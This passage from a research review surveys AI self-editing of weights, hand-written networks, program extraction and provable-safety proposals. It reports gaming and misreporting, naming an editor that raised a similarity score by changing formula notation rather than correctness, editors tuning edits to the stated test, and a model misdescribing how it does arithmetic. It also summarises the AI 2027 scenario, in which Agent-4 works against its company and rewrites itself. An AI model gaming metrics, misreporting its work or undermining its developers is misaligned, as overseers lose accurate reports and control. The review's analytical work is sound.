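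Fan and colleagues report all of their first eight sessions with this procedure. In sessions 3, 4 and 7, the model rejected everything it tried. These are the other five:

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved practice problems | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 2 | In layer 63, subtract five times the component along a measured direction | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
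| 5 | Raise the log forgetting rate by 0.5 in layer 62 | +0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Lower the log forgetting rate by 0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

The new problems were 490 questions that no session had seen, and the model answered each one eight times. The unedited model got 57.2% right, and the edit from session 8 raised this to 63.8%. The gain from session 1 was small enough to be due to chance, but the gains from sessions 2 and 8 were not. The practice check was only a rough guide, since it gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score. It allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the limit in the final test.

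As with the small model, the main problem was unfinished answers. The unedited model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the new problems, and the edit from session 8 cut this to 26.1%. In an earlier session, the model had found that 96% of the practice answers it finished were correct, and concluded that its reasoning was sound but took too long to reach an answer. Only 5.6% of the answers to the new problems ended in a loop, so many of the other unfinished answers had simply run long. A higher token limit would probably have let some of them finish without any edit, though every answer would then take more compute.

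The model's method was much closer to research than Qwen3.5-0.8B's guesses. In that earlier session, the model compared its activity on finished and unfinished answers, found the largest difference in late layers, and weakened the corresponding direction there, which made things worse. It then re-estimated the direction at layer 8 from 40 answers and removed 5% of it. All three of its tests favoured this edit, and accuracy on the new problems rose by 1.1 points.

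The much larger gain in session 8 is harder to credit to this kind of analysis. It came from adding the same number to one kind of weight throughout the model, which a blind search could easily try. Fan and colleagues don't report a comparison with random search. The model's explanation is that the edit makes the layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Yet the best edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B made its first layer forget more slowly. The two results could be compatible, since the models differ in size and the edits affect different layers. But without a test of the opposite change in the same layers, the edit's success is weak evidence for the explanation.

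Fan and colleagues also supplied some of the strategy. They instructed the model to start with its wrong and unfinished answers, find the parts responsible and test them at several strengths, and they gave it a function for removing a direction. The model therefore didn't work out the whole approach by itself, though new researchers get similar help.

### Repairing deliberate damage

A second experiment by Fan and colleagues is better evidence of diagnosis, because they knew where the damage was. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with large random numbers. The damaged copy solved no problems. They told the undamaged model that some values in the copy were corrupted, but not which ones.

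The model's first repairs targeted the early layers and failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in the others it checked. The model capped every weight in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median. Its diagnosis was still widespread damage, so it did the same to 19 other matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It also recovered most of its accuracy on image tasks, although the model had used only text problems to find the repair.

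Fan and colleagues then tested the parts of the repair separately. The copy solved 55.0% of the problems with only the damaged matrix changed, and one problem out of 200 with only the other 19 changed. The model had found the fault, but it wrongly concluded that the damage had spread, and the extra changes lowered the score by 22 points. An engineer might well have run the same comparison of largest and median weights, and real weaknesses are rarely so easy to spot.

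Smaller models from the same family did badly at both tasks. The model with 2 billion weights wrote that it was a text model without weights it could edit. The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to their own weights. The 4-billion version withdrew its edits at the last moment, but the 9-billion version submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues ran only one complete session per task with each model, so the exact size at which the ability appears is uncertain.

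A model with 0.8 billion weights could improve itself when one with 9 billion couldn't, probably because of who did the testing. Ling and colleagues used a program that rejected every proposal that lowered the practice score, whereas Fan and colleagues left their smaller models to interpret the tests themselves. Unlike the smaller models, the 27-billion-weight model could design tests and mostly act on the results.

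### What editors can tell from the weights

An editor that understands a network should be able to work out some of what the network does before changing it. Takehi and colleagues also tested this, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play and the language a tiny transformer had trained on. It couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it saw their attention patterns. In a single reply, it also repaired a network that was failing to control a simulated car, changing 3.5% of the weights. It wrote other small networks from scratch, and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) interprets these as ordinary programs in network form.

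These successes depended partly on tools. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a model that had to read weights without running code. The model mostly did arithmetic on a few weights and filled in the rest from general knowledge, instead of tracing how information moves through the network. The paper warns that an edit which raises a score may come from search rather than understanding.

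Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tried to rule out that kind of search. Their reading tasks forbid the editor to run the network at all, and their repair tasks limit how often it may do so. A repair scores

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and D is the loss in other abilities. The terms u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that the editor used. If an edit achieves half of the possible improvement, reduces other abilities by 10% and uses half of each budget, its score is 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.95 · 0.95, or about 0.36.

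On the reading tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. These tasks included finding induction heads and working out what a model had learned from fine-tuning. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.57 on the nine repair tasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 on all 13. These scores are lower bounds, because any run that the automatic audit flagged counts as zero until a person reviews it. When repairing a language model, no editor came close to a solution fitted by gradient descent.

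The editors were also bad at recognising which repairs were impossible. Marasini and colleagues mixed possible repairs with ones that would need knowledge the model never had, and asked the editors to refuse the impossible ones. The Claude models scored about 0.49, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. An AI with this weakness that tried to improve itself could spend a lot of effort looking for a faulty part when it actually lacks an ability.

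In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) tested editors on small language models whose neurons and attention heads they had shuffled, so that an editor couldn't recognise a public model. On a scale where 0 is no improvement over a baseline and 100 is a perfect result, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 51.0 across tasks in reading, editing and teaching skills. Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight editor, averaged 7.5. Because Qwen3.8-27B is about the size of Fan and colleagues' model, success at one repair may be weak evidence of general editing ability.

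Some of the results go beyond removing an obstacle. In a task that required new facts, six of the eleven editors closed more than half the gap between the unedited model and a perfect score. In another task, two editors closed more than 90% of the gap for answer set programming, a style of programming that models rarely see in training. These results are better evidence that editing can add an ability than anything in the work on steering. But the rules for most of the skill tasks allow any computation except gradients, including a search through candidate edits, so a high score doesn't show how the editor found its solution.

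### Editing compared with ordinary methods

A model has little reason to edit weights itself if gradient descent does the same job more easily. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares the two methods on six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or adding 7 to a number. The model to be edited, which has about half a billion weights, answers roughly 89% of questions correctly when the prompt contains 16 examples, but almost none when it contains only the question. Four editors received the 16 examples and had to make the model do the task without them in the prompt.

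In the runs they finished, the editors averaged between 88.5% and 93.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for several kinds of fine-tuning on the same 16 examples. The differences are too small to show which method is better, and they partly reflect what the editors already knew, since the editors wrote additional examples, some of which matched the hidden test questions. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra dropped to 81.0% and Gemini 4 Argon to 85.8%, both below every kind of fine-tuning.

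In most runs, the editor measured how the 16 examples shifted the residual stream and wrote that shift into the weights. Often it used a few neurons that activated only when the prompt had the expected format. Nobody had given the editors this method, though most had prior knowledge of the research on it. Random edits of the same size produced almost none of the shift. The editors also did more than apply the method mechanically, since a script that did only that worked for opposites and capital cities but failed at translation and arithmetic.

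The edits were brittle, however. When Skianis and Likas phrased the tasks as questions and answers, the model edited by Claude Fable 5.1 got only 13% right, compared with 48% for a comparable fine-tuned model and 89% for the original model with examples in its prompt. Editors that were told several phrasings would count did much better, so the brittleness arose largely because the others had optimised for the test described to them.

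In one variant, Gemini 4 Argon received the test inputs without answers and a one-sentence description of the task. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that worked digit by digit and got every unseen number right. These circuits added a new algorithm to the weights, which most edits by people do not do. But each circuit needed about ten million weights, and both made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose to 34 in one case and to 752,686 in the other. A perplexity above the number of tokens in the vocabulary means the model predicts worse than if it assigned every token the same probability.

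Koltcov and colleagues compared an AI editor with standard procedures. The editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, modified a mathematics model with 1.54 billion weights. One of its goals was to bring the model's answers to differential equations closer to reference answers. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, it raised the similarity score by 24 to 32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another, but the share of correct solutions didn't change. The editor had found that the score depended on notation and had changed how the model wrote its formulas.

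The editor did make a real improvement on another task, sorting short comments by emotion. The classification score rose from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Koltcov and colleagues then used a standard statistical method, with no language model, to choose new values for the weights the editor had selected, and this scored 0.42. So the editor contributed mainly by finding where to intervene and what form the change should take. Koltcov and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary search could also have found that.

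### What would count as understanding

A model that improves itself through understanding should beat random search on an equal budget, predict what its edits will do, and become better at finding the next edit.

Random search is a fair baseline only if it can try the same kinds of edit as the model it is compared with. Ling and colleagues' random sampler couldn't use directions measured from the model's activity, so it would be too weak a baseline for GPT-6 Astra or Qwen3.5-27B. A better baseline would measure directions from randomly chosen pairs of answers, then pick the layer and strength at random. If it found gains of 6 points as often as Qwen3.5-27B did, the model's reasoning would have added little.

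Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the damaged matrix but wrongly predicted that the other 19 would matter. When it edited undamaged weights, it mostly explained the results afterwards, and many of the changes it predicted would help did harm. A good explanation should also predict the effect of the opposite edit. For example, an explanation based on forgetting should predict what happens when a layer forgets more slowly.

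There is no sign yet that an edited model becomes a better editor. Ling and colleagues found no clear benefit from having the edited model take over the editing in their loop. When they continued the loop for eight more rounds, the ordinary runs mostly stalled. On MATH-500, one run gained three points, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

This isn't surprising, because Qwen3.5-0.8B answered questions with its written reasoning turned on but proposed edits with it turned off. An edit that stops loops in the reasoning therefore had no obvious way to improve the proposals. Qwen3.5-27B does reason while it edits, so a version that reaches conclusions more reliably might also achieve larger gains in a session. Fan and colleagues suggest letting the edited model run the next session but haven't reported trying it. One such session would prove little, because results vary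 widely. If the withdrawn attempts count as zero, their eight sessions gained between 0 and 6.6 points, with an average of 1.4. To tell whether the edited model is the better editor, they would need many sessions with each version, all starting from the same weights.

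## Building a successor from understood parts

Someone editing a trained model can rely on everything else the model has learned, but a designer who starts from nothing has to supply an algorithm for each thing the system should do, a way to run those algorithms, and the knowledge they draw on. One way to get an algorithm is to try to work out what an existing network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. A designer who already has an algorithm can write it directly into the weights of a new network. The most demanding approach is to build the system from components, specify what each one should do, and prove that it does it.

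### A network that adds on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Fifty hours after 100 o'clock, the clock has passed 112 and started again, and it reads 37. A programmer needs one line for this, where % gives the remainder after division:

c = (a + b) % 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do the same task and then worked out how it did so. The network had one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 steps of gradient descent it got nearly all the others right too.

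By then it had learned to add by trigonometry. For each number a, the network holds the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and raising a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a full turn. The attention and MLP blocks combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
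sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then score every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. If a is 100 and b is 50, the right answer, 37, makes a + b − c equal to 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, so the total is 5 if all the frequencies count equally. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because its angle is only 1/113 of a turn from a whole number of turns, but its total over all five frequencies is about 1.4.

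Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did the task slightly better than the network it came from.

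A faithful translation of this network into code would compute five cosines for each of 113 candidate answers. The code would not look like a remainder calculation, so someone would still have to notice that one line computing a remainder gives the same results. Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for because they had set the task. The one-line program is also far easier to change, because a new modulus requires changing only one constant, whereas the network would need new input and output vectors. For a task that people can already program, extracting the program from a network takes more work than writing it directly. Extraction would be useful for tasks that networks do well and nobody knows how to program.

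### Turning networks into code automatically

Reverse-engineering the modular addition network required experts. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates the whole process for simpler networks that read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. MIPS first uses gradient descent to train the smallest network it can find that does the task perfectly. It then looks for order in the hidden states. If they form a few tight clusters, MIPS treats the clusters as combinations of bits, and if they lie on a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then has a lookup table from old states and inputs to new states, and it searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

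The hidden states of a network that added binary numbers formed four clusters, which is two bits. MIPS turned the network into a Python program that repeats two rules for each pair of digits x and y:

output = carry XOR x XOR y
new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, in binary. Nobody had put it into the network or into MIPS.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. The tasks were favourable, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped any that their networks didn't learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 of the ones MIPS solved. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is now only of historical interest. MIPS found a program for addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. Some failures came from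 networks that stored a quantity as a continuous number rather than an integer. In others, noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it.

Two papers from 2026 extend program extraction to transformers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a transformer that is meant to be read. Its residual stream is a growing list of separate numbers. An attention head can only copy one earlier number, and each unit in the MLP blocks takes just two numbers as input. Gradient descent starts with blurred versions of these choices and gradually sharpens them until each is definite. A program then tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest number in a window, and fits a formula to each unit. For the task of reporting whether two bits differ, the extracted program simplifies to

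x + y − 2xy

which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, but a simulation of motion in a magnetic field was right only 2% of the time. The design also gives people some control over which algorithm training finds. A network that had to output the larger of two numbers normally did it by arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues took away the units that do arithmetic, gradient descent found an attention head that copies the larger number instead.

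*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates ordinary small transformers into a programming language whose operations match what attention and MLP blocks do. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps behave linearly, but the resulting program can be enormous. For finding the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer network became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then remove whatever makes little difference to the output. This reduced both programs to the same three lines, which count the characters and use the counts as scores.

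They accept a program if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. Among tasks where the network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, they extracted such a program for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). When a network failed on longer inputs, extraction also failed. Such networks have probably learned a patchwork of shortcuts that no short program matches.

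Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that an entire language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data vary so much. Individual skills might be easier to extract as programs. One program they extracted, which copies strings that have no repeated characters, is the induction circuit, and researchers have found induction heads in real language models.

### Programs compiled into weights

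A designer can also start with a program and build the network from it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tracr takes a program written in RASP, the language family that Huang and colleagues use, and computes the weights of a transformer that runs it, without training data or gradient descent. Lindner and colleagues built it to make test cases for interpretability research, where it helps to know the right explanation of a network beforehand. A compiled network does only what its program does, so the designer still has to find the algorithm.

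Language models can now supply both the algorithm and the weights for networks that play small games. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write such networks in a single reply, without running any code or playing the games. The Breakout network, which clearly outscored a trained one, has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. It ignores the bricks. Its first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and its second layer moves the paddle there.

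Large weights let a network follow a rule like this exactly. In a simplified version, suppose a neuron receives

1,000 · (landing column − paddle column) − 500

Because columns are whole numbers, the result is at least 500 if the ball will land to the right of the paddle, and at most −500 otherwise. The neuron therefore acts as a switch, either fully on or fully off. GPT-6 Astra's network has weights of up to 1,000 to produce this behavior. In a Breakout network trained by gradient descent, nearly every weight was in use and the median size was 0.08.

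*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested whether the written network is a program in another form. The team gave the network's weights and the rules of the game to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions, and told them not to run the network. Each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. GPT-6 Astra also wrote new networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout. These averaged 515 points, while its network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so it hadn't simply remembered a network from its training data.

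Gradient descent set none of these weights, although it did train GPT-6 Astra itself. The comparison with trained networks is less impressive because the trained Breakout network was weak. Other researchers have reached about 679 points with a well-tuned version of the same training method, though their scoring may differ. In another game, Seaquest, the trained network scored 88.9 points and GPT-6 Astra's network scored 53.1. GPT-6 Astra's networks also scored only half to two-thirds as much as the Python programs it wrote for the same games.

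The largest network in *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) has 1.5 million weights and plays Go on a small 9 by 9 board. GPT-6 Astra wrote it with the help of Python, basing the design on concepts that human players use, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether the opponent could capture the group on the next move. When GPT-6 Astra couldn't run the network before submitting it, the network won 54 to 55% of games against two small trained networks. When it had 50 runs to test and correct the network, this rose to 81 to 84%. Against a trained network of the same size, the network won 26 to 43% of games without test runs and 70 to 79% with them.

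Here, too, gradient descent produced only the opponents. Maier points out that these opponents chose their moves without looking ahead, that nobody tested the network against an established Go program, and that nobody compared it with the same rules written as ordinary code. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether turning the rules into a network helped.

### Recognising digits

Breakout and Go have exact rules, and a good strategy for them fits in a short program. Most tasks people use neural networks for aren't like that. For example, nobody can write down precisely which arrangements of ink count as a 9.

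The Turing Institute team therefore asked GPT-6 Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images. It made three attempts, and the networks contained detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops. On average they got 49.6% of test images right, recognising most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. A trained network of the same design got 96.7% right, and a few lines of code that compare each image with the average image of each digit got 82.0%.

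Claude Fable 5.2 did much better when it could see how its networks performed. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave it a different network with 5,994 weights and up to 50 attempts to set them. The rules forbade any fitting, regression or search. After each attempt, Claude saw the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images, its loss, and a table of which digits it mistook for which. The three runs ended at 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on test images Claude never saw. The best run was about as accurate as ordinary training after 50 gradient steps, and all three were still improving when they stopped.

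In that run, Claude began with templates it drew by hand, which classified about 71% of the digits correctly. It added detectors for loops and corners and reached 83% after 18 attempts. Toumbourou counts 22 of the 50 attempts as measurements, which Claude used to learn about the digits. At attempt 31, Claude rebuilt its classifier from those measurements, and accuracy rose to 89%.

Claude built this network without gradient descent, but it relied heavily on the images. Hand-drawn knowledge of digits took it to about 71%, and most of the later gains came after it had measured real handwriting. The network is still designed, since Claude chose each part for a reason, but a designer of larger systems would probably also have to learn from data in much the same way.

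Toumbourou compares the method to computer vision in the 1990s, when engineers designed the features by hand and trained only the final classifier. Yann LeCun and colleagues complained in 1998 that the design work had to be redone for every new problem. If an AI does this work, redoing it takes less effort, but the AI must still do it for everything its successor is supposed to recognise.

### A language model filled with counts

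By one measure, the most ambitious system with written weights is a language model from November 2026. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Neon design a program that reads 31.8 billion tokens of text and fills 7.96 GiB of tables with statistics. Some tables record which tokens tend to follow the last one to five tokens. Others allow gaps between the tokens, group synonyms, or record which concepts go together. The tables make up more than 97% of the model's stored bytes, and no gradient step changes them.

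Gradient descent then trained a transformer with 103 million weights on another 10 billion tokens. The tables provide likely next tokens, and the transformer learns how much to rely on each one in each context. The complete model reached a perplexity of 46.4 on new text, compared with 52.1 for a transformer of the same size without the tables. The tables therefore improved the model about as much as making the trained part 1.5 times larger would have.

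The 97% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's ability comes from design. A small trained network provides most of that ability, and the huge tables improve it somewhat. Gemini 4 Neon decided what the tables would count, but nobody designed the individual entries, which were determined by the text. The entries are still much easier to understand than trained weights, because each one records how often something occurred in a known collection of text.

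Readable storage has practical advantages. Kim added a separate layer that records each new fact's subject, its answer and the internal state in which the model needs that answer. After 10,000 additions, the model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time and left 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions unchanged. With fine-tuning, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the new facts, and the training ruined its predictions of ordinary text. But writing facts into the tables themselves failed, because the last few tokens before an answer usually come from the standard wording of the question and don't identify the subject.

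Some systems generate weights that no person designed. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained one network to output the weights of a second network that adds modulo any chosen prime. The first network was almost perfect for primes it had seen in training and partly successful for new ones. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) turns a plain English description, such as a request to flag important lines in a log file, into a small neural program that runs on the user's own computer. It uses a compiler with 4 billion weights and an interpreter with 0.6 billion, both much larger than any of the hand-written networks.

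In both cases, the network that does the task is no longer trained directly, and training is applied to the network that writes its weights. GPT-6 Astra is also a trained network that writes weights, but it explains what each unit of its game networks is for, and other models can check the explanation by translating the weights back into code. Without such an explanation, a network written by another network is no easier to understand than one trained by gradient descent.

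### Specifications and proofs

Someone who has extracted or written a program still needs to know that it works. *Provably safe systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI only in forms that provably meet requirements specified by people. An AI would learn a skill, and automated interpretability tools would extract the learned algorithm as code. Another AI would then look for a proof that the code meets its specification. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is simple and mechanical, so people could rely on a small checking program without trusting the AI that found the proof. The paper also proposes chips that would run only code with a valid proof.

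Michaud and colleagues, who include Tegmark, carried out a miniature version with their binary adder. Its specification is that the output must equal the sum of the two inputs. For each pair of digits, the extracted rules guarantee that

carry + x + y = 2 · (new carry) + output

The left side can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The output is 1 when that number is odd, and the new carry is 1 when it is 2 or 3, so the two sides always agree. If the digits so far are right, the next one is too, so the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues checked this with Dafny, a tool for verifying programs, though they had to do part of the work by hand.

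Tests alone could never establish this, because there are infinitely many inputs. They could for addition modulo 113, since anyone can run the trained network on all 12,769 pairs without understanding it. Language models have far too many inputs for that. The Qwen vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ texts of just ten tokens.

Later work on "guaranteed safe AI" relaxes the requirement that people understand the system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The AI could still be an opaque trained network if the verifier can show that its actions stay within the limits. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the model of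 the world is accurate.

Critics object that nobody can specify general intelligence. The adder has a one-line specification that doesn't mention carries or any other detail of the method. A definition of a handwritten "9" precise enough for a proof would already be a digit classifier. Nobody knows what a specification would look like for a system that gives medical advice, writes novels and manages projects.

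Supporters can reply that they need to specify only safety. A rule such as "never open both valves at once" is precise, and a verifier could enforce it on a controller of any intelligence. This is a good reply where the dangers are physical and well understood, but it is weaker where the harm depends on how people respond to what an AI writes, because the world model would have to predict people. Safety rules also don't help a designer make a successor capable, since a machine that does nothing would satisfy most of them.

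Even a perfect specification doesn't supply an algorithm. It is easy to specify a program that outputs a valid proof of a given theorem, and a checker can verify the result, but neither shows how to find a proof. Trained models have become very good at that kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. So the shortage of powerful AI mathematicians, a serious obstacle to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan in 2023, is probably no longer the main one. The plan still lacks specifications for most useful abilities, as well as programs to prove things about.

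### The distance to a frontier model

Among these systems, the largest that people can fully read are very small.

| Approach | Largest example | What it does | What gradient descent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a program from a network | A four-layer transformer, reduced to three lines by Huang and colleagues | Finds the most frequent character | Found the algorithm |
| Write all the weights | GPT-6 Astra's Go network, with 1.5 million weights | Plays Go on a 9 by 9 board | Trained the AI that wrote it, but set none of its weights |
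| Write most of the weights | Kim's model, with 7.96 GiB of tables and 103 million trained weights | Predicts text | Trained the network that uses the tables |
| Prove that a program meets its specification | The binary adder of Michaud and colleagues | Adds two binary numbers | Found the algorithm |

Every fully designed or extracted system in the table does one narrow task, while OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as handling software engineering, scientific work, tax forms and circuit boards. This difference in ability is a better guide to the gap between these systems and GPT-6 Astra than the number of weights, because a designer could make the Go network ten times larger and it would play no better without better rules. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra, but the open model that edited its own weights has 27 billion weights, 18,000 times as many as the Go network.

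Parts of a designed successor could be ordinary code, which the Turing Institute team found to be the better and more efficient way to express a strategy. But much of what language models are good at, such as recognising a 9 or understanding a sentence, has no known program. Claude's digit network is the most encouraging result for abilities like these. Claude needed 50 attempts and 10,000 labelled images to write 5,994 weights that tell ten symbols apart, and the network made more than twice as many errors as the trained network in the Turing Institute's test, which had a different design.

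## Whether understanding would outperform gradient descent

Nearly every useful ability of today's AI systems came from gradient descent. An AI would have a reason to edit itself or engineer a successor only if its understanding could produce a better result than more training would, or the same result with fewer resources. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how that might happen.

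### From Agent-4 to Agent-5

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help develop the next, and trains every model up to Agent-4 with gradient descent. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human speed.

The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. In November, Agent-4 comes to understand its own cognition. It then rewrites its own circuits, which Kokotajlo and colleagues compare to an engineer reducing tangled code to a few lines of Python. The result is Agent-5, "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program". Much of Agent-5 is readable code, though very long and arcane.

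They suggest that the research might go through four steps:

1. Agent-4 runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and develops theories of how they learn. One puzzle it might explain is grokking, where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples.
2. It uses these theories to find understandable, more efficient algorithms for tasks such as recognising images, or predicting text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
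3. It works out which of its techniques still succeed on larger networks, and improves them until some scale efficiently.
4. It applies those techniques to itself and identifies its important circuits.

This account joins the two scenarios. The work starts like self-editing, with an AI analysing its own weights, and ends with a system whose parts an AI has largely designed. Researchers have begun the second step by extracting algorithms for addition and for counting characters, but they have extracted nothing close to GPT-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't treat the later steps as easy. Earlier in their story, this kind of analysis is too hard even for Agent-3, which already writes code at superhuman speed. They admit that guessing what such systems would do is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

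The case for Agent-5 depends on four premises: that gradient descent misses large improvements because it searches locally, that networks learn narrow tricks even where general algorithms exist, that an AI can understand a large network well enough to rewrite it, and that cheap AI labour is most valuable in research that needs more thought than computing power.

### Where gradient descent gets stuck

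Gradient descent only makes small changes that help immediately. So does evolution, and Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the human eye. The nerve fibres of the retina run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. An engineer would put them behind, as in an octopus, but no series of small, immediately useful changes led there from our ancestors' eyes.

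Where the gradient is zero, the loss may curve up or down along each direction, and gradient descent is trapped only if the loss curves up along all of them. If every direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024 with ten directions and practically zero with a billion. The common picture of a ball stuck in a valley, with a deeper valley beyond the next hill, is therefore misleading for a network with billions of weights.

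The directions aren't really independent, but experiments support the general idea. Dauphin and colleagues found in 2014 that when the gradient of a small network vanished at a high loss, many directions usually still led down. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues separately trained image classifiers from different random starting points, then found curved paths between the finished networks along which the loss hardly rose, so what had looked like separate valleys were connected. Developers of large language models also tend to stop training because their computing budget runs out, while the loss is still falling.

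Kokotajlo and colleagues can accept all of this and still claim that progress can be slow in one region of possible designs while a much better design lies far away. Such cases are easy to construct, though nobody knows how many valuable abilities are like them. Suppose the right answer depends on whether 20 secret positions in a random string of 100 bits contain an odd number of ones. A network that has found 19 of the positions still does no better than chance, so training doesn't reward it for getting close. Someone who recognises the problem can write one equation per example and solve it with little more than 100 examples.

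The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote easily beat a trained network of the same architecture, so it might be a real case of understanding outperforming gradient descent. But the trained network was weak, and poor tuning explains its low score at least as well as gradient descent getting stuck in the loss landscape does.

The human brain is a better reason to expect large missed improvements. Even Agent-4, in the story, is about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than a brain. If real systems lag by anything like that much, today's training methods are very wasteful. But the brain is also a learned network, and hardly anyone would call it readable. Its efficiency is evidence of better ways to learn, which an AI might find without turning a network into code.

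### Heuristics and calculators

Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that language models often learn complicated tricks for particular domains instead of general algorithms. They give the example of arithmetic, where models are much worse than calculators. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum, others work out that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

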